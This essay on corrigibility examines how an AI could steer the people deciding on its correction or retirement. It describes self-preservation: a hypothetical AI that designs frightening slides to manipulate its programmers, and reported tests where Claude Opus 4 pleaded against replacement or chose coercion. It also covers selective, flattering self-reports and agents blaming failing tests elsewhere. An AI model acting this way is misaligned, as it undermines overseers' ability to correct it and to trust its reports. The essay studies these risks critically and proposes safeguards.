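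*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI safety, describes an AI that submits its plans to people even after calculating how they would correct it, because that calculation could be wrong too. On this view, Albert shouldn't treat the predicted refusal as the committee's decision. It should show the neutral slides and ask for the committee to meet quickly.

Deference does harm if Albert is right and the committee is slow. One commenter argued that if people would certainly regret their decision later, manipulating them is in their interest. Another found it inconsistent that Albert could be so certain yet unable to explain why. The reply was that people can understand evidence without being moved enough to act on it. That is true, but it doesn't help the programmers, who can't distinguish an AI that is right from one that is equally sure but wrong.

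### AI systems that do not model people

Garrabrant and Kumar (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggest a more radical way to prevent Albert's problem. They want researchers to put more effort into AI systems that have no model of human thinking or preferences, and which therefore couldn't have predicted the programmers' reactions.

Garrabrant and Kumar give the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system and supplies arguments and measurements to support its design. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to its reviewers probably is good. If it also models the reviewers, the design may look good because the AI tailored it to them. They compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of students who studied past papers. They add that a small design error could turn an AI with an accurate model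 of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them.

Leaving people out doesn't make the review fully independent. If reviewers reject flawed designs and the developers keep adjusting the system, the process still selects for designs whose flaws the reviewers miss. Garrabrant and Kumar expect this selection to be weaker because it happens only when the developers make a change, not throughout the AI's own search.

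They acknowledge that it would be hard to tell such a system what people want, or to turn its theorems and inventions into a better future. Even a transit system is for people, and puzzles reveal something about whoever made them. They also note that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to learn about people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Today's chatbots learn from human text, so the proposal would need a different kind of system.

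An AI that advises overseers about itself would lose the ability to tell what they already know or how they might misread a result. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists a related unsolved problem, which is how an AI could explain things to its programmers without optimising them for how well the explanation works.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* considers a compromise in which an AI may model minds only in approved, simple ways. As a special case, the AI could understand some of its programmers' intentions, but not enough to manipulate them. Developers would need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI was modelling a person or anything people partly affect. A commenter on the article doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability, and thought an AI that became unsafe when it started thinking about people must have a deeper fault.

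A simple model of people might be enough for some forms of corrigibility. Christiano's 2017 essay points out that an AI doesn't need a very accurate picture of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the button. Albert's frightening slides depended on knowing which films these particular programmers had seen. But an AI can steer its overseers without such detail. It only has to know that they will probably think better of it if they hear about the errors that count against it and not about those in its favour.

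### Four roles in one decision

Suppose an AI writes code, and its overseers run a security test on 100 pieces of it. The test rejects 30, so they plan to retrain the AI, using the test to decide which code to reward. They would call off the retraining if they thought no more than 10% of the code was unsafe.

The AI has read the test and knows it is faulty. The test accepts only one way of fixing a certain weakness, so 24 of the 30 pieces it rejected are safe. It also passed ten pieces that the AI now recognises as unsafe. So there are 16 unsafe pieces, six that the test caught and ten that it missed. The overseers should still retrain the AI, but they should repair the test first.

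The figures are invented, but this kind of fault does occur. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts from code security tests and traced several kinds of error to tests written with one particular implementation in mind.

The overseers could give the AI any of four roles.

| Role | Who chooses the questions | Who chooses the timing | Who has the last word before the decision | What the overseers conclude |
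|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody asks the AI anything | The overseers | The overseers | 30% unsafe, so they retrain with the faulty test |
| Witness who answers questions | The overseers | The overseers | The overseers, who can ask again | 6% unsafe if they ask only about the rejected code, so they cancel |
| Reporter who files a fixed form once | Whoever wrote the form | A deadline set in advance | The overseers, because the AI can't reply | 16% unsafe if the form covers both kinds of error, so they repair the test and retrain |
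| Advocate facing an opponent | Both sides | The rules of the hearing | The opponent, if the rules say so | Between 6% and 16%, depending on what the opponent finds |

*Silence* removes the AI's choice of message only if it is compulsory, because an AI that could decide when to speak would also send a message by staying silent. Even if silence is compulsory, the AI may have influenced the evidence earlier, as Anthropic's agent did when it helped analysts choose their methods. The overseers also learn nothing about the fault, so their retraining would penalise the AI for 24 safe pieces of code and reward it for ten unsafe ones.

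As a *witness*, the AI has less room to steer because the overseers choose the subject. They would naturally ask why it failed 30 times. An honest answer would reveal the test's 24 false alarms but not the ten flaws it missed, so they would cancel a retraining that the AI needs. A truthful answer could therefore lead to a worse decision than silence. The overseers could avoid this if they thought to ask whether the test had also passed anything it shouldn't have. A general question, such as whether there is anything else they should know, would help them find what they had missed but would also let the AI choose what to tell them.

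A *reporter* has to address everything on a set form, whether or not anyone thinks to ask. The form could require a list of every verdict the AI disputes, in either direction, with evidence that someone else can check. The AI should file it after every test, including those it does well on, so that it can't save its complaints for the tests it fails. Allowing only one filing per test also stops it from adjusting its case to the overseers' reactions. The AI could still steer them through how it described each item and how hard it looked for errors in its own favour. The main weakness is that nobody can write a form that covers every problem. If the retraining data were faulty and the form covered only the test, the overseers wouldn't hear about it. They also couldn't clear up a misunderstanding without letting the AI speak again.

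An *advocate* may openly steer the decision, and an opponent protects the decision from being steered wrongly. Here the AI would emphasize the 24 false alarms, and an opponent with access to the code would look for missed flaws. If the opponent found five of the ten, the known total would rise to 11%, and the retraining would go ahead. If it could see only what the AI disclosed, it might find none.

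The role of advocate has another drawback. If developers trained an AI to win arguments against its own retraining, they would strengthen the motive that corrigibility is meant to remove. It would be safer to have someone else argue the AI's side and call the AI as a witness.

### The duty to report

Limiting the AI's part in the decision can be less cautious than these comparisons assume. An AI that kept quiet about the ten unsafe pieces of code would hardly be corrigible. Christiano wants AI systems to help people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. Soares and colleagues would likewise have an AI report safety measures that break, and a faulty security test is one of these. An AI that steps aside whenever its own correction is at stake would withhold information that corrigibility requires it to share. If nobody else knows about the fault, the AI's silence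 could lead the overseers to make the wrong correction.

This objection is strongest if the AI knows more about its own faults than anyone else does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes research in which models trained on insecure code could state that the code they wrote was insecure, without having been trained to say so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But it also cites work in which models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

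Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a more negative result. They asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour. The average correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when a model saw the exact test questions, but asking the same model about AI agents in general worked about as well, at 0.28. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering to themselves, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

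Training may improve such reports. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, note that the main weakness of questioning models about their aims is that models can lie. They propose training models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. They tried it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling habit, and it produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of them. On another model, with 52 implanted habits, the add-on revealed 16, while the unaided model admitted two. But that model never disclosed the aim behind its habits, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. An overseer worried about steering may need to know the aim more than anything else.

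In the security test example, the AI can identify the fault without introspection because it has read the test, and a programmer can confirm the fault by reading it too. Because the report can be checked, it is valuable even if the AI can't reliably explain its own motives.

Without such a check, a complaint about a test may be of little use. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave AI coding agents a series of software changes to make. In 367 cases, an agent finished a stage with tests still failing, and in 321 of these it said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. Some of those statements may have been true, but an overseer who hears the same explanation so often can't use it to tell a faulty test from faulty code.

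### Facts without recommendations

The AI could volunteer facts but not recommendations, as one way to reconcile the duty to report with the danger of steering. It would tell the overseers that the test accepts only one kind of fix, and leave them to decide about the retraining.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations are the greater danger. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to compare an existing AI system with a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every comparison twice, once in the role of each system. Thirteen models favoured their assigned system both times in more than 40% of comparisons. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and the bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal. The models may partly have been acting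 out their roles, but an overseer would get slanted advice either way.

However, the slant extended beyond the recommendations. When a model played the existing system, it often brought up switching costs and operational risks that nobody had mentioned, but when it played the replacement, it dismissed the same costs as negligible. An AI barred from making recommendations could still list those risks as relevant facts.

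The line also fails in the example of the security test. "The test wrongly rejected 24 safe pieces of code" is a fact, and an overseer who hears only that will probably cancel the retraining. A recommendation might even do less harm, because if the AI said openly that it would rather not be retrained, she would have a reason to ask what it had left out.

So the rule must also require the AI to report facts on both sides, including those that count against the outcome it would prefer. A fixed form can require this for errors its designers foresaw. For other errors, the AI would have to judge which facts were relevant, and the overseers would need someone else to look for omissions. The overseers could still ask for the AI's recommendation after reading the facts and writing down their own view.

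Urgent facts are harder to fit in. If an AI discovers that tonight's retraining would disable its monitoring, it shouldn't wait for the next form. But if it may interrupt whenever it thinks a matter is urgent, it regains control of the timing, and Albert sincerely thought Bertram was urgent. The overseers could let it raise an alarm at any time, provided the alarm only brings the committee's meeting forward and never lifts a limit by itself.

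Under that rule, Albert would report what it knew about Bertram, how it had found out, and what it didn't know, such as whether the company meant to keep Bertram running. It would also say that it had designed slides to frighten the programmers into agreeing. The committee might still decide too slowly, and Albert would have to accept that.

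## Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and the rules on how a model may contest its replacement

Albert is imaginary, but real models have since argued against their own replacement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote appeals in safety tests. Thousands of people also campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, although nobody has shown that the model set out to recruit them.

### Pleas in a test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, Opus 4, like earlier models, strongly preferred to argue for its survival by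 ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers". When the researchers left it only coercion or acceptance, it usually chose coercion. However, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models.

The pleas don't prove that the model wanted to survive. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about threatened machines, and a prompt about replacement and long-term consequences can lead a model to write another. An email can affect its reader just as much whether the model has a real aim or is only continuing a familiar story.

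A plea is an attempt to steer the manager who receives it, but at least it is an open one. She knows who wrote it and what the writer is asking for, so she can take the writer's aim into account, as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does with the prosecutor's.

The choice of recipients is harder to make allowances for. Suppose, with invented figures, that any one of five managers can postpone the replacement, and that a plea has a 20% chance of persuading each. If the model may write only to one named manager, the chance of a postponement is 20%. If it writes to all five and they decide independently, the chance is 67%, even if every email is true, relevant and frank about its purpose. To prevent this, the company would have to limit when the model may write and to whom, as well as what it may write.

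Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias towards its own side of all the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested. That is encouraging, but the comparison with later models is indirect, because the researchers asked the models for a judgement and gave them no one to lobby. A model could judge the two systems fairly and still send a plea against its replacement.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

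OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts GPT-4o's time as the default at 451 days. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted that there was no transition period, and that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5.

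Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said that newer models now met those needs and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima noted that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. It also reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm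 was difficult to contain.

The campaigners' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about notice. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, one of the hosts mentioned thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the chat. OpenAI still went ahead, as its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, confirms, but the page adds that software developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface.

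The protest in August 2025 changed OpenAI's decision within about a day. The protest in February 2026 failed, even though Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked then. By February, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, few users still chose the model, and the company had built some of what users liked about it into its successors. Popular pressure may have worked in August mainly because OpenAI had less reason to resist it.

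### The users' attachment and the authorship of their messages

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first withdrawal. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, such as friendship or grief, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow.

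Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. But 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that there was no equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a specific demand, slightly more called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility than for continued access to the model.

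These figures describe the campaigners, who aren't typical of GPT-4o's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing in public may exaggerate their grief. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and hasn't finished checking its reliability.

OpenAI's handling of the change may also have caused some of the anger. In Lai's sample, 16 of the 31 posts that described the change as coercive, with words such as "forced", also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. These are too few posts to establish a cause, but the pattern is consistent with people disliking the loss of a choice without warning, whatever they think of the model.

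There is much less evidence that GPT-4o's own messages contributed to the campaign. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a summary of a broadcast, reports a speaker's impression that many of the messages OpenAI employees received looked AI-generated. Even if the speaker was right, that doesn't show which model wrote the messages or whose idea they were. A daily chatbot user who wants to complain to a company would naturally ask the chatbot for a draft. Lai and Wu's classification of what the posts expressed can't show who drafted them either.

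*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas that persuade their users to promote the personas' interests, for instance by helping to "awaken" more of them. Lopez went through hundreds of accounts on Reddit and other sites that seemed to show this. These cases make it more plausible that a chatbot could encourage someone to campaign for it. But Lopez went looking for striking cases, so the essay can't show how common they are or how many people in the GPT-4o campaign had such an experience.

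A chatbot that talks about its own survival may also have got the idea from its user. The Guardian said one GPT-4o chatbot's talk about itself reflected ideas and language from months of conversation with the man who used it. To separate the model's influence from the user's, researchers would need users' permission to read their conversations. They could then check who first mentioned GPT-4o's retirement, and whether the model offered to write a petition or only agreed to write one when asked.

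### Influence without an aim

GPT-4o could affect the decision to replace it without having any aim of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it made the answers too flattering or agreeable. An agreeable model is likely to encourage a user who has already decided to protest, just as it might encourage the user's other plans. If enough users are fond of the model, its ordinary conversations can lead to a campaign to save it.

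Developers could end up selecting for models that have this effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warmer model and a plainer one have ten million users each. If the developer retires the warmer model, one user in 1,000 will protest, which is 10,000 people. If it retires the plainer one, one in 100,000 will, which is 100 people. A developer that gives way to more than 1,000 protesters will keep the warmer model, and after several such decisions, most of its remaining models will be ones that people protest to keep. Neither model is steering anyone, so a choice rule wouldn't prevent this selection.

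Some of GPT-4o's warmth may also survive in its successors. OpenAI wrote that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. This may simply have been a sensible response to what customers wanted, but it would be more troubling if the trait they wanted to keep had made them dependent.

According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher warned that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, and regarded their attachment as a safety concern. The warning is reasonable, but a company could misuse it to dismiss any complaint as a result of the product's influence. The creative professional who lost a working method had a real grievance, whatever caused their preference for GPT-4o.

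A developer can take users' protests over a model's retirement seriously without treating them as evidence about safety. The protests are a good reason to give more notice or improve the replacement, since their size helps show how much users will lose. But people who are fond of a model will probably protest whether or not it is dangerous, so the number of protesters is very weak evidence about the risk of keeping it in service. The developer needs other evidence to judge that risk, such as tests and records of harm.

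### Interviews before retirement

Anthropic officially lets its models comment on their retirement. Under commitments it published in late 2025, it interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and documents any preferences the model expresses about future models. It also keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) says that retirement can deprive users of a model they value and researchers of access to it, and may pose risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

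Anthropic reports that in a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and do more for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page to help users move between models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It asked for a way to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", according to the AI services firm OwnYourAI, and Anthropic gave it a weekly essay series.

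The interview mainly limits when the model speaks and to whom, because Anthropic chooses the time, the questions and the listeners. This makes the model more like a witness than an advocate, and it can't seek out the manager most likely to give way. Anthropic has normally decided to retire the model before the interview, so a persuasive answer is less likely to prevent that.

In the interview, the model still chooses what to emphasise. Sonnet 3.6's request for more help for users attached to a model was considerate, and nothing suggests a hidden purpose. But a model trying to build public sympathy for models like itself might make the same request, and readers couldn't tell the difference from the transcript.

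Opus 3's interview had a fixed audience inside Anthropic, but a request it made there led to regular public essays. This seems harmless for a retired model writing reflections. It would be riskier for a much more persuasive model whose retirement was still in dispute, because the essays could deliberately build public opposition to the retirement, as GPT-4o's conversations may have done by accident. Anthropic could prevent this by letting models ask for anything in an interview but refusing any request for a larger audience until the decision is final.

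### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Anthropic's constitution covers Claude's conduct outside retirement interviews. Under it, Claude may not use techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason, and it should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Claude may object to Anthropic's decisions, for instance by raising concerns in the conversation or declining to take part, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining.

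The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (2026), quotes a passage that applies when a model is asked to help replace itself. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it has to be open about this, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It must not secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. If Anthropic asked Claude to write training data for its successor, Claude could therefore refuse, but it couldn't hand over poor data and pretend to have tried. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good rule on the whole.

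The ban on exploiting weaknesses is a content rule. The disclosure test works more like a choice rule, because it covers how Claude influences someone, not only what it says. It resembles Breakey's sunlight test and could catch an AI that picked true arguments for their effect on an overseer and would rather she didn't know. But Claude has to apply the test to itself, and it would feel no discomfort about disclosing its influence if, as Byrnes fears, it sincerely regarded that influence as good advice.

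The constitution also restricts how Claude may pursue a disagreement. An objection in the conversation reaches the person who gave the instruction, who can answer it. Unrequested emails to every executive, like the pleas in the Opus 4 tests, are harder to reconcile with this restriction. Open refusal can also exert pressure. If Claude is the only system able to prepare its successor's training data on time, its refusal may delay the replacement more effectively than any argument. Developers can reduce that pressure by making sure another system or a person can do the work.

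Microsoft has put more emphasis on obedience. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced that the company wanted to build subordinate, controllable superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. The company then published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

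A duty to accept shutdown applies once somebody has decided on it. By itself, it doesn't limit what a model tells its overseers while they are still deciding, which facts it selects or whom it tells. A model could persuade its overseers to postpone its shutdown ten times without breaking the duty, as long as it would have complied at once if they had gone ahead. The duty is still valuable because it lets overseers reliably act on their decision, but protecting how they reach that decision requires a second rule.

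Neither Anthropic's rules nor a duty to accept shutdown would clearly have prevented the GPT-4o campaign. Users were free to write to OpenAI, and a model can follow every rule about how it expresses disagreement while its users campaign on its behalf. Before release, developers could test how strongly people become attached to a model. They could also instruct it not to help with campaigns about its own future, but then someone with a fair complaint about its retirement would have to write it without help from the model they normally use.

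### Whether a model should have a hearing

Some people think a model should be heard because it may have interests of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If it does, retirement could matter to the model as well as to its users, and it would be unfair to decide without asking the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the interviews and the preservation of weights excellent first steps and wanted Anthropic to find practical ways to keep older models accessible. Some of GPT-4o's supporters went further. About 12% of the posts with specific demands in Wu's collection made claims about rights or welfare, a category that covers both people and AI.

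Giving models a hearing might also make them safer, whether or not they have interests. In the Opus 4 tests, the model tended to plead when it could, and its worst behaviour came in a scenario that removed that option. A model with a legitimate way to object might have less reason to look for an illegitimate one. The tests don't establish this, because the researchers built the scenario to provoke extreme behaviour and didn't test whether an official channel would prevent it. A model that objected through the channel and lost might behave no better than a model without one.

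On the other side, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, criticise Anthropic for presenting an AI system as something close to a person. They worry about the harms of humanising such systems and recommend basing the constitution's ethical terms on human rights law. The problem is worse with a persuasive model, because a hearing encourages it to appeal to its listeners' sympathy on a subject where nobody can check its claims.

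A model's answers about its own retirement may be very weak evidence of whether it has interests. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has interests. A model with interests would object to retirement 90% of the time, and a model without them would object 80% of the time because it learned from people who fear death. After hearing an objection, she should raise her estimate only to about 11%, but a moving statement could easily raise it much further. These figures are invented, but training can clearly shape the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about its retirement, while Claude Opus 4 pleaded when faced with a fictional one.

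This is a good reason not to let the plea decide the case, but a weaker reason to ignore it. An organisation could have one group interview the model about its preferences and another decide whether it is safe to keep in service. The interviewers could grant requests that are easy to meet, such as a support page for users, and pass on any checkable facts about safety, but not the model's wording. The group deciding on safety could then check a claim that a test was faulty without reading an appeal written to move it.

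Preserving the weights makes this arrangement fairer to the model, because the developer can reverse a retirement that turns out to be a mistake. The developer can consider the model's case after the shutdown, when delaying a decision no longer keeps the model running. Preservation also gives supporters something to campaign for. Wu counted 976 posts that called for long-term preservation or independent use of GPT-4o, including the release of its weights, which would let people run the model themselves. A developer that retires a model because it is dangerous has to keep the weights secure, and it can no longer shut the model down once it has released them.
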